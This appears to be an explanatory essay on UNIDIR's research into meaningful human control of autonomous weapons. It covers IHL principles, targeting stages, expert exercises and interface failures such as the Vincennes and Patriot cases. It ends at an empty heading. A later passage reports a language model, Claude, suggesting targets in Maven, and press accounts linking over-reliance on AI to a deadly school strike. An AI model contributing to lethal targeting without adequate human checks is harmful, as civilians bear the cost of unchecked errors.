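# UNIDIR's research on human control and human-machine interaction in decisions to use force

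## What did UNIDIR make of the idea of "meaningful human control"?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that has studied disarmament and security since 1980. It works from Geneva, advises governments and trains diplomats, but it does not make law, and its papers do not necessarily reflect the views of the United Nations. Most of its money comes from voluntary contributions. According to UNIDIR's *Funding and support* page, 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, gave it 12 million US dollars in 2025, while the UN's regular budget contributes only a modest amount. In 2013 UNIDIR began a project, with money from the Netherlands and Switzerland, on what States should consider when they set policy on increasingly autonomous weapons.

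An autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. This is a working definition, since States have never agreed on one. They discuss such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Governments first met to discuss them in May 2014, at an informal four-day meeting of experts. Since 2017 the talks have continued in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, so a few States can block decisions.

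Any weapon must also be usable within international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim at combatants and military objectives but not at civilians, so a gunner may fire on a tank and not on the school bus behind it.
- **Proportionality:** the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so one parked army lorry does not justify bringing down an occupied block of flats.
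- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, for example by waiting until a market has emptied before they strike the depot beside it.

Military writers often sort weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop". A person is in the loop when the weapon needs human approval to act, as when a pilot picks out a tank and fires a guided missile at it. A person is on the loop when the machine picks its own targets but the person supervises it and can stop it. Many ships carry guns that work this way to defend against incoming missiles. Humans are off the loop when nobody supervises the weapon or intervenes. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and destroys those it finds.

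UNIDIR distrusted these labels from the start. Its *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which grew out of a three-day expert meeting that March, treats autonomy as a characteristic of particular functions rather than of a whole weapon, so a system may navigate by itself while a person still chooses the target. Being in the loop does not guarantee much control either, because the person who decides to fire may depend on data that machines have gathered, processed and interpreted. UNIDIR took an example from *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, in which a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but controls almost nothing.

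### Control over what?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36. UK ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded that human control had to mean more than setting some parameters of a mission. For each individual attack, it required that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, that a person start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the result.

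The project's second paper, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), credits Article 36 with the phrase and notes that people were already leaving off its ending, which specified what humans should have control over. UNIDIR lists three readings: control over the weapon system, its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), or each individual attack. It regards all three as possibly valid and asks only that speakers make clear which they mean.

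The choice matters more than that even-handed treatment suggests. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy-like munition to search a stretch of coast for radars. If control means control over the weapon system, the commander probably has it, having tested and programmed the munition and chosen when and where to launch it. If it means control over the critical functions, nobody has it, because the munition acquires, tracks, selects and attacks targets by itself after launch. If it means control over the attack, the answer depends on the circumstances. The commander can judge the strike in advance if the area is small, the flight lasts a few minutes and the intelligence about what is there is recent. But if the munition loiters for hours over a long coast, the launch decision covers events that the commander could not have assessed.

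UNIDIR's earlier paper had leaned towards attacks as what humans should control, because IHL defines the term. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attacks are acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", but this definition doesn't establish where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36 (2014) wanted States to discuss this gap, because a State that may count a week of autonomous hunting for targets as one attack can meet a requirement for human control with a single decision.

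### "Control" and "judgment"

The main official alternative in 2014 was the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR thought "control" was more precise than the "loop" and less passive than "judgment". It also liked the word "meaningful", which draws attention to the quality of the control, and it read Article 36's concept as implicitly making people responsible for decisions on each attack.

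This argument has some merit. The US sentence governs how engineers design a weapon, and a design that allows judgement does not oblige anyone to exercise it over a given strike. But the directive was stronger than a comparison of the two phrases suggests, because it also set specific rules. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to select targets, though never people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for human reactions. Most other weapons that select their own targets needed the approval of three senior officials before development and again before fielding, with a waiver for urgent military need. Article 36 offered no comparable rules or procedures. The Department of Defense did leave "appropriate" undefined, and it kept the wording when it reissued the directive in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that this kept the ambiguity too.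 The GGE Chair's draft text of December 2025 uses both nouns, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Reasons for the concept, and the gaps in it

UNIDIR gave four reasons for building the discussion around meaningful human control. People without technical training can understand the idea. It starts from an aim that States might share, keeping some control over all weapons, so they don't have to predict how robotics will develop. It fits IHL, which implies human judgement and assigns responsibility to people. It also leaves room for ethics and for the legal concept of the "dictates of the public conscience", which narrower legal or technical approaches tend to neglect. These reasons are mostly diplomatic. They show that the phrase can keep very different delegations in one conversation, but they don't show that it can be used to distinguish lawful weapons from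 unlawful ones.

UNIDIR saw much work left to do on that second task. Military control covers a chain of activities, from collecting intelligence and identifying the target to weighing proportionality and deciding to attack. The paper left open whether human control is equally necessary at every stage, a question UNIDIR took up in its 2020 model of military decisions. Two further problems are harder because they arise where autonomy is most useful.

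The first is lost communications. Armed forces want autonomy for places where an enemy jams the radio link, which also prevents an operator from supervising the weapon. The US directive partly addressed this by requiring that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it loses its link, not select targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. Paul Scharre's two-part essay of July 2014, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, described two options for a weapon that has been cut off. Militaries can restrict it to fixed targets that a person picked beforehand, much as with a cruise missile, or let it search for targets itself. Only the first option keeps a human decision behind each target, but it rules out attacks on moving targets, which are the reason militaries would want the weapon to search.

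The other problem is that, between opponents with similar technology, machines may decide faster than people can follow. UNIDIR asked how people could keep control under those conditions but did not propose an answer. It had narrowed the question in its earlier paper, suggesting that a fixed system used as the last defence against an incoming missile might be acceptable at machine speed even if a system that launches attacks at that speed is not. UNIDIR also thought the claim that future wars will require superhuman reactions needed much closer examination.

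### Eight parameters

The longest part of the paper considers what control would consist of in practice. It goes through eight parameters and raises doubts about nearly all of them.

In UNIDIR's view, control begins with the operator and the commander understanding what the weapon does and what effects it has. They also need to know what else is in the target area. As the weapon's critical functions become autonomous, the weapon takes over assessing that context, and it becomes unclear who is accountable for an attack that doesn't go as the commander intended. UNIDIR suggested studying Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that defends against missiles, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, to find out why such highly automatic weapons had caused so little concern.

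Limits on space and time are the most familiar tools. A commander can confine a weapon to a certain environment or area. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, can accept targets only inside a designated box. The law already limits the active life of some weapons: a 1907 Hague convention does so for unanchored sea mines, and a CCW protocol does so for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. Article 36 explained that if the area is small and fixed and the time window short, a commander can know what else the weapon might hit. UNIDIR worried about what happens later, because soldiers have always put weapons to uses their designers did not plan. A time limit means little if the system switches itself back on when the period ends, and nobody can easily confirm that a submarine drone out of radio contact has stopped acting autonomously.

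Predictability depends largely on those first three parameters. A system that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a city, and one that its programmer finds predictable may surprise the commander who uses it. UNIDIR adds that a predictable action can have an unpredictable outcome. A sensor-fused weapon, for example, scans a patch of ground and strikes the first object that matches a programmed signature, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The rule never varies, so an engineer can say exactly what the weapon will do. But as Article 36 pointed out, tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. What the weapon destroys therefore depends on which vehicles are in the area. Testing the weapon can't establish that, so the commander has to know the area as well as the weapon. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, treated predicting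 the outcome as part of what control over an attack means.

The type of target and the weapon's mobility can help separate easier cases from harder ones. States might permit more autonomy against objects than against people, and more in a fixed system that guards a base than in one that roams in search of targets. UNIDIR doubted that either distinction would be enough by itself. An "anti-materiel" weapon can kill many civilians in a town, and attacks by a stationary weapon must still meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality.

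The last two parameters concern any future rule more than the weapon. One is the standard of compliance. Armies expect soldiers to obey IHL every time and can punish those who do not, but no machine is free of error. This leaves open whether a commander may deploy a system knowing that some fraction of its attacks will break the law, and what would replace punishment. The other is verification, or how outsiders would know that a State follows the rule. UNIDIR proposed starting from the limited transparency that already exists for ordinary weapons.

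UNIDIR's list has held up fairly well as a checklist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a list with much the same entries: predictability and limits on task, target, environment, time and movement. The ICRC's list also includes human supervision and the ability to intervene, which UNIDIR did not make a separate parameter. UNIDIR's list has no weights or thresholds, so two States could apply all eight parameters to the munition over the coast and reach opposite conclusions.

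### Two rival frames

Delegates had heard other ways of organising the debate at the May 2014 meeting, and UNIDIR examined two of them.

One approach was to ask only how predictably a weapon would comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). The argument is that the law already balances military need against humanity, so weapons should be tested against it. This is attractive because states have accepted the rules, and testers can in theory measure compliance before deployment and compare it with that of human soldiers. On this view, it would be hard to reject a machine that obeyed the law more often than people do.

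UNIDIR's objections to this approach were partly practical. Test conditions may not resemble the battlefield, and figures from the best laboratories will overstate the performance of copies that other producers make or that commanders modify in the field. A computer also needs data to stand in for legal judgements, and UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that counted every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant. Proportionality is even harder to translate into data because, as Article 36 had observed, nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage. UNIDIR's deepest objection was that the approach assumes IHL has already settled every ethical question, including any that autonomous weapons raise for the first time. This objection will not persuade those who believe existing law is enough, as several governments did.

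The other frame was human intent, the idea that no machine should take a life unless a person meant that to happen. It directly expresses what many people find wrong with autonomous weapons, and it ties violence to human purposes. But intent is hard to prove. UNIDIR asked whose intent counts (the designer's, programmer's, manufacturer's, commander's or operator's) and what evidence would show it. If writing the software already expresses intent, almost every autonomous weapon meets the standard. Intent also covers only part of the ethical concern.

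UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control includes both predictability and intent, so supporters of all three frames have common ground. They do, but a government that wants only compliance testing can therefore endorse the phrase as readily as one that wants a person behind every shot. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) stated the disagreement more clearly than UNIDIR had. Some people see control as a principle that helps weapons comply with existing law, while others see it as an additional requirement, without which a weapon would be illegal even if it met every rule of IHL. The UNIDIR paper does not choose between these views.

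### The catapult and the undefined word

In his July 2014 essay, Scharre tested the concept against existing weapons. He criticized minimum standards proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons. Under these standards, a commander must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any change, take an active mental part in the attack with time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping it quickly. Scharre wrote that, read strictly, the standards would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". Nobody can stop a catapult's stone in flight, and archers and gunners have long fired at places they could not fully see.

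The objection succeeds against those standards, but it is much weaker against Article 36's version, which asks for "adequate" information and has no abort requirement. Horowitz and Scharre made the same point, preferring "adequate" to "full", and proposed a different test: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to ensure that their action is lawful, and the weapon's design and testing and their own training give them effective control. A catapult crew can pass this test, and so can the air and missile defences that at least 30 countries had at the time.

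UNIDIR only cited Scharre's point in a footnote, next to the open question of whether a rule on control would cast doubt on existing technologies. It could have replied more strongly that long use does not prove that control was adequate. Scharre himself wrote that the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, in part because people did not fully understand how it worked. Article 36 noted that neither manufacturers nor States had published which civilian objects sensor-fused weapons might mistake for targets. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor a missile until impact, so Brimstone's ability to choose its own targets was of little use there. It is fair to test any definition of meaningful human control against existing weapons, but a sound definition may exclude some of them.

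The other standard complaint is vagueness. Without a definition, Horowitz and Scharre warned, the phrase risks being a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means. UNIDIR had already argued that a precise definition may not be necessary, since IHL instruments also leave "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined. The comparison helps less than it seems to. "Unnecessary suffering" does show that States can accept a broad term, but "indiscriminate" is a weaker example because Additional Protocol I spells out what makes an attack indiscriminate. Both terms were also already in binding treaties, with a practice of interpretation around them, while meaningful human control was in none. Article 36 (2015) gave a better reply when it observed that some of the States that called the concept vague also promised that their weapons would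 always be under human control, which they should be able to explain.

UNIDIR concluded that the concept offers a way to discuss these weapons but is "not a solution to the technical, legal, moral and regulatory questions they pose". Article 36 (2016), which coined the phrase, likewise wrote that it had always presented the idea as a way to structure a debate, not to conclude one. UNIDIR thought that how far the phrase could advance the talks depended on whether States would take up the hard questions underlying it, and it expected that work to be social and political before it was technical or legal.

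## Where in the path to an attack do people exercise judgement?

UNIDIR's 2014 paper left open whether human control is equally necessary at every stage of an attack. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) sets out those stages. By then most States agreed that control had to mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but they didn't agree on what else it meant. Merel Ekelhof had written a doctoral thesis on how armed forces distribute targeting decisions, and Giacomo Persi Paoli had been an officer in the Italian Navy for 14 years. They drew the process as an iceberg. The tip is the part outsiders notice, when a weapon finds and strikes something. The earlier stages are underwater, with the political decision to use force at the bottom.

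The Spanish edition of UNIDIR's infographic, *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), lists 24 tasks in order and gives the military meaning of each alongside the legal check. Eighteen of the tasks come before the visible mission.

### The iceberg, level by level

Political leaders decide whether to use force at all. A single government, the Security Council or an alliance such as NATO can make that decision. The legal check is whether the UN Charter permits the use of force, for example as self-defence. The leaders also set political aims, which become more specific at each level above them in the drawing.

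At the strategic level, commanders translate those aims into military objectives and a description of what success would look like. They decide which kinds of target their forces may attack, such as transport or power lines, and which are restricted or forbidden. Rules of engagement set when, how and with how much force troops may act, and may be stricter than the law but never looser. The casualty threshold is the number of civilian casualties that political authorities will accept before a commander has to ask a higher level for permission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn against confusing this number with proportionality. If the threshold is five, a strike expected to kill three civilians needs no special permission, but it would still be unlawful if it only destroyed one parked lorry.

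Individual targets enter the process at the operational level. Suppose the target is a fuel depot on the edge of a town. Analysts work out how much the enemy depends on it. Staff check the intelligence and confirm that the depot is a lawful military objective. The air, land, naval or special forces then nominate it for a ranked list. Specialists calculate which weapon would destroy it and how many are needed, a task known as weaponeering, and estimate the damage to anything nearby. After consulting legal advisers, the commander can approve the target, with or without conditions, suspend it, reject it or refer it to someone with more authority.

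Tactical planners then take over and study the depot's size and materials, how far fragments will fly, whether the fuel will cause further explosions, and when civilians are usually nearby. They might move the strike to three in the morning because the night shift at the bakery next door starts at four. They also prepare for surprises such as lost communications, have equipment modified if necessary, and brief the crews. The mission begins only after this planning, and it has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

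Armed forces call the full process deliberate targeting, and it takes time. For targets that appear too late for it, armed forces use dynamic targeting, which follows largely the same steps faster and with less analysis. The model does not cover direct contact between enemy forces or self-defence, where a lot of shooting happens.

The iceberg shows that a label such as "in the loop" usually describes only the last few steps. It also shows where decisions occur, but it doesn't establish which of them a person has to make, so it leaves the question from 2014 unanswered. It describes how a well-run military is supposed to work, in terms borrowed partly from Western doctrine. UNIDIR later wrote that force used through this process "in strict compliance with relevant laws and rules" is never random or arbitrary. This is nearly true by definition and doesn't help with armed forces that skip steps.

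### One attack, and the life of a weapon

The iceberg is easy to confuse with the weapon life cycle, which UNIDIR and the GGE also discuss. The iceberg follows a single attack from political aim to damage assessment, while the life cycle follows a weapon from design and testing through legal review, training and deployment to its use and the review of that use. A munition model has one life cycle but may be used in thousands of attacks, each with its own path.

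Over a weapon system's life cycle, people decide which functions to automate, what data to train the software on, how many errors are tolerable and what operators must learn. According to Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, legal reviewers would need to anticipate how the system performs in its intended settings, model the ways it could fail, check that the test conditions resemble the real ones, and judge whether the people using it could foresee or respond to problems. If the software keeps learning after deployment, they may have to repeat the review.

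These are judgements about a type of weapon. Only those planning or carrying out an attack can judge whether to strike a particular depot on a particular night, and how much harm to people nearby to accept. A reviewer can establish that a seeker distinguishes tanks from buses in desert trials, but can't know that a bus will break down beside a tank during a later attack. Even a careful commander can do little about a seeker that engineers trained on the wrong pictures. The two processes influence each other at a few points, mainly when test results shape the rules for a weapon's use and when lessons from an attack go back to the designers.

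### The table-top exercises

UNIDIR then asked experts how much autonomy they would accept at particular steps. Between September 2020 and June 2021 it ran six regional exercises with 198 experts from 75 countries, some nominated by governments and others invited independently. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) presents the results. It names only 71 of the 75 countries, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine and India but not China, Israel or Turkey.

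After a pilot, the organisers dropped the underwater part of the iceberg to leave more time for discussing the mission. They merged "fix" and "track", which left five steps, and offered four levels of control for each: full direct control, in the loop, on the loop and off the loop. Experts chose the "most suitable" level for each step, first in general and then in four land scenarios from a war between two States. The scenarios varied in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether it was inhabited, whether its location was known, and the risk to civilians and civilian infrastructure.

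Technical experts took "most suitable" to mean what was feasible now or soon, military experts took it to mean what would bring an advantage, and legal experts took it to mean what the law would allow.

| Step | Technical experts | Military experts | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find; fix and track | Mostly on or off the loop | Mostly on or off the loop | In the loop where civilian risk was higher |
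| Target, with higher civilian risk | Open to in the loop | Open to in the loop | More often full direct control |
| Engage | Strictest step overall in most scenarios (no split by profession published) | Same | Same |
| Assess | Full direct control or in the loop | Spread across in, on and off the loop | Full direct control or in the loop |

All three groups would accept looser control at the "target" step where civilian risk was lower. The exception at the "engage" step was when the target's location was known and the risk to civilians was low or absent. Views then divided almost equally among all four options, including no human supervision.

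The following example illustrates these preferences using the same parameters, but it is not one of UNIDIR's four scenarios. An enemy rocket launcher with a crew of three is hidden somewhere on the outskirts of an inhabited town and moves after every salvo. A commander has a loitering munition that could attempt every step by itself.

1. **Find.** The munition searches the area and compares what its camera picks up with stored images of launchers. Most technical and military experts would let it do this under supervision or alone. Legal experts would want a person to confirm its findings, because civilians are close.
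2. **Fix and track.** It detects a long vehicle under some trees. Before anything else happens, someone has to be sure that this is the launcher and not a lorry carrying pipes. If the vehicle then drives into a schoolyard, the earlier view that an attack would be lawful no longer holds.
3. **Target.** The rules of engagement have to be checked against the facts, and the expected civilian harm weighed against the value of destroying the launcher. Many legal experts would give this work entirely to a person. Technical and military experts would also accept software that prepares the answer for a person to validate.
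4. **Engage.** With a high civilian risk and a target whose location was unknown at the start, this is where the experts wanted the strictest control. A person orders the strike and can still call it off.
5. **Assess.** Did the launcher burn, who was hurt, and is a second strike necessary? Military experts were fairly relaxed about autonomy here. The others were more cautious, with some reason, since a decision to strike again starts a new attack on a scene that the first one has changed.

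If the target is instead an unstaffed fuel depot at known coordinates in an empty desert, staff can identify it, estimate the damage and approve the strike days ahead, which leaves much less to decide at the moment of release. This may be why the experts split on such cases. If so, those who accepted such strikes were relying on earlier human judgement rather than doing without it. With the launcher, the facts a person needs exist only once the munition has found it.

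The preferences for individual steps can't simply be added together. Experts said that the right degree of autonomy at one step depends on what happens before and after it, so someone who accepted an unsupervised search may have expected a person to check the result. The legal experts who accepted less than full direct control also assumed that operators could always communicate with the weapon. Military experts disagreed about the problem of lost communications, which UNIDIR had raised in 2014. Some stressed the advantage of a weapon that can work under jamming, while others stressed the loss of control.

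The scoring has other limits. Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote that it was meant to trigger discussion, not to collect statistically significant data, and they give tendencies instead of percentages. Some participants thought they needed to know about their own forces and the enemy's capabilities, which the scenarios left out. The organisers also excluded decisions to develop or acquire weapons, weapons testing and review, and decision-support software used for planning. An exercise on the underwater part of the iceberg was still in preparation. All four scenarios took place on land, and UNIDIR added air and naval settings only in its 2026 compendium.

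### Do the results support the conclusion?

Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that systems that perform every step of the targeting cycle without any human control or supervision are "not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". This conclusion goes beyond what the exercises showed.

Few participants chose full autonomy across all the steps, and few chose no autonomy at all. Most wanted a person involved somewhere. These scores can't establish that a whole class of weapons is unlawful, because some participants did choose full autonomy and the scores come from four scenarios that UNIDIR expressly did not intend as a catalogue of permissible uses. No scenario emerged as a clear case for prohibiting, or permitting, every degree of autonomy across the whole cycle.

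The Harpy, which worked off the loop long before 2021, is a counterexample to the claim about feasibility unless launching it counts as human control. If it does count, the conclusion hardly applies to any weapon, because somebody nearly always decides to launch. One could answer that the Harpy never performs the "assess" step because it destroys itself, but that defence relies on a technicality. Later in 2021, Spazian and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the exercises, restated the finding with the words "in all likelihood", which is more defensible.

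The evidence better supports a second conclusion, that autonomy in selected tasks might be feasible, desirable or lawful, depending on the circumstances and on proper legal and operational frameworks throughout the weapon's life. The experts' answers varied with the target and the danger to civilians, as this conclusion implies.

Some of the technical premises are also out of date. The organisers told participants to assume that progress over the next five to ten years would be incremental. Technical experts described AI as narrow and brittle, and the report called a single system that could apply what it learned on one task to another "an aspirational concept". The report also described military AI as in its infancy, predicted that autonomy would arrive gradually, and noted that fully autonomous cars were not available to the public.

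Driverless taxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several cities, and general-purpose models have entered military targeting. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the language model Claude, running inside the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In both accounts, Claude is very different from the single-task software the experts had in mind. The ICRC's *The shifting battlefield* (2025) mentions a joint operation conducted entirely by uncrewed systems, although people may well have been steering them.

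These changes weaken the case that full autonomy is infeasible, but they have less effect on the other two claims. A more capable model may recognise a launcher more reliably, but jamming can still cut it off from its operator, and it can still work from bad data. Better software also does not settle whether the law allows software to judge proportionality, which was an open question for the legal experts in 2021.

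### Can control be spread too thin?

One objection to the iceberg is that if human control consists of many decisions by many people, a State can call an attack controlled by pointing to the minister who authorised the campaign, the lawyers who reviewed the rules and the engineers who tested the weapon. Yet possibly none of them considered the specific target at the time of the attack, and each can reasonably assume that somebody else did. Spazian and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that when a weapon makes many complex "decisions" to carry out an order, the causal link between the order and its effects can weaken, and that responsibility for preventing unintended harm does not necessarily rest with one person. Article 36's demand for control over each individual attack is meant to prevent attacks in which nobody has considered the target.

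One objection to relying on a final approval is that it means little if the earlier work was poor. An officer who approves a strike rarely sees the target directly and has to rely on files that other people prepared. Voss writes in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that decision-makers rely on intelligence to judge whether something is a military objective, whether the expected harm is proportionate and which precautions will work. Another approver at the end with the same file may therefore contribute little beyond a formal sign-off.

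A missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 bears on both arguments. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system unconnected to the main military database. It also found that some staff expected Maven, which Palantir makes, to flag such problems. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

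If the press accounts are right, Minab supports the objection, because people worked at many points in the process and none of them established what the building was that morning. It also supports the reply. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* places the probable failure in target development, before approval, and says that a legal review based on the same stale data would not have exposed it. A rule requiring only human involvement somewhere in the process, or only human approval at the end, could have been fully met at Minab. Catching the error would have required someone with the time and the duty to check the file against a current image.

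## Can an operator control an autonomous weapon through an interface?

An operator who has the time and the duty to check a target still has to do it through a screen. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for UNIDIR, Ioana Puscas (2022) examined what the screen and controls must provide for the operator to have any real control. She reviewed the technical literature and interviewed eight experts, but ran no experiments.

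Most of Puscas's evidence comes from automated systems such as cars, aircraft and air defences, which researchers have studied for much longer than autonomous weapons. She argues that the lessons also apply to autonomous weapons because users often can't tell automated and autonomous systems apart and may have the same trouble with both. That seems right for boredom and misplaced trust, which come from people. It is less certain for software that keeps learning after delivery, because the older studies covered little software of that kind.

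### What the operator needs

The operator first needs situation awareness. Puscas, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides this into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose an operator supervises the munition hunting a rocket launcher on the edge of a town. The operator perceives a long vehicle under some trees and four people beside it. Understanding means connecting this with the facts that a salvo came from this road ten minutes ago and that the four people are carrying school bags. Projecting means working out that the vehicle will probably pass the school gate within minutes, because the crew usually moves after firing. An error at one level carries over to the next. If the picture is too coarse to show the bags, the operator can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion.

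The operator also needs the munition itself to be observable, predictable and directable. It is observable if the screen shows which vehicle it has selected and what mode it is in. It is predictable if the operator knows what it will do next, for instance whether it will dive in thirty seconds unless someone objects, or turn away if the radio link fails. It is directable if the operator can make it wait or break off in time. An abort button only makes the munition directable, and an operator who can't see or predict what the munition is doing won't know when to press the button.

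### Why supervision fails

People cannot stay alert for long in front of a screen on which almost nothing happens. John Hawley worked with the US Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, much of that time as an engineering psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a general asking in 2004 how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Some people stay vigilant better than others, and training helps, but Puscas notes that errors still increase the longer anyone spends on supervisory work.

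The more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its operators are to notice a problem and take over successfully, because they have had little practice at handling failures and their manual skills fade. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. For example, Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing on the 2003 Patriot shootdowns quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

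A more reliable machine can still be safer overall, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system makes one wrong attack in 1,000 and its supervisor catches half of them, so one in 2,000 gets through. An improved version errs once in 10,000, but its bored supervisor catches only a tenth of the errors, so about one in 11,000 gets through. The conundrum is a reason not to assume that the supervisor is an equally strong safeguard however reliable the machine is.

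Operators can trust a system so much that they stop checking it, or so little that they ignore correct warnings. Puscas cites research on cars that found a particularly dangerous range between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is handling more than it is.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Puscas attributes this to a badly designed interface and too much trust in Aegis, the ship's combat system. She writes that the display made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship when it was moving away.

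The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the airliner was flying towards the ship and was about nine miles away when the captain decided to fire. The crew's mistake was about its altitude. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet.

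Aegis had recorded the climb accurately. The petty officer's own console and that of the officer who passed his reports to the captain would both have shown it, but the large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. The crew already believed that they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter, and medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject data that contradict what they expect. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), puts more of the blame on the system. The computer had moved the airliner to a new track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet that really was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

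The F-14 identification probably also resulted from an interface problem. The device that read aircraft identification codes did not follow a target automatically, so an operator had to move its range setting by hand. The device was still set to the airfield the airliner had left, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The charge of over-trust in Aegis fits the Vincennes crew less well. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, so the crew made that judgement themselves, and the officer who advised the captain testified that he had relied on people he considered reliable rather than on the data. A clearer case of over-trust occurred on a nearby frigate, USS Sides. Cox writes that its commander saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

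Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision while also fighting Iranian small boats. Crowe still recommended examining a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

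### Patriot

Puscas also discusses the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. She writes that the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She treats the two events as one incident, although they went wrong in different ways.

In the first, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had "about one minute" to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Puscas takes her figure of ten seconds from an earlier paper by Cummings (2006). The two figures may measure different periods, since a crew could have a minute from the first warning but much less once the computer is about to fire.

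The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so more time would have helped only if they had also learned to use it. A better screen would not have solved the other problems. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

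The second shootdown happened even though commanders had responded to the first by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had taken another look. Hawley recounts that radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, destroyed the F/A-18. The officer had directability, since the system carried out his command, but not predictability, since he didn't know, or had forgotten, what the command would cause.

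These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. A strict human check can protect friendly pilots by making a weapon nearly useless for its main task.

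### Four remedies

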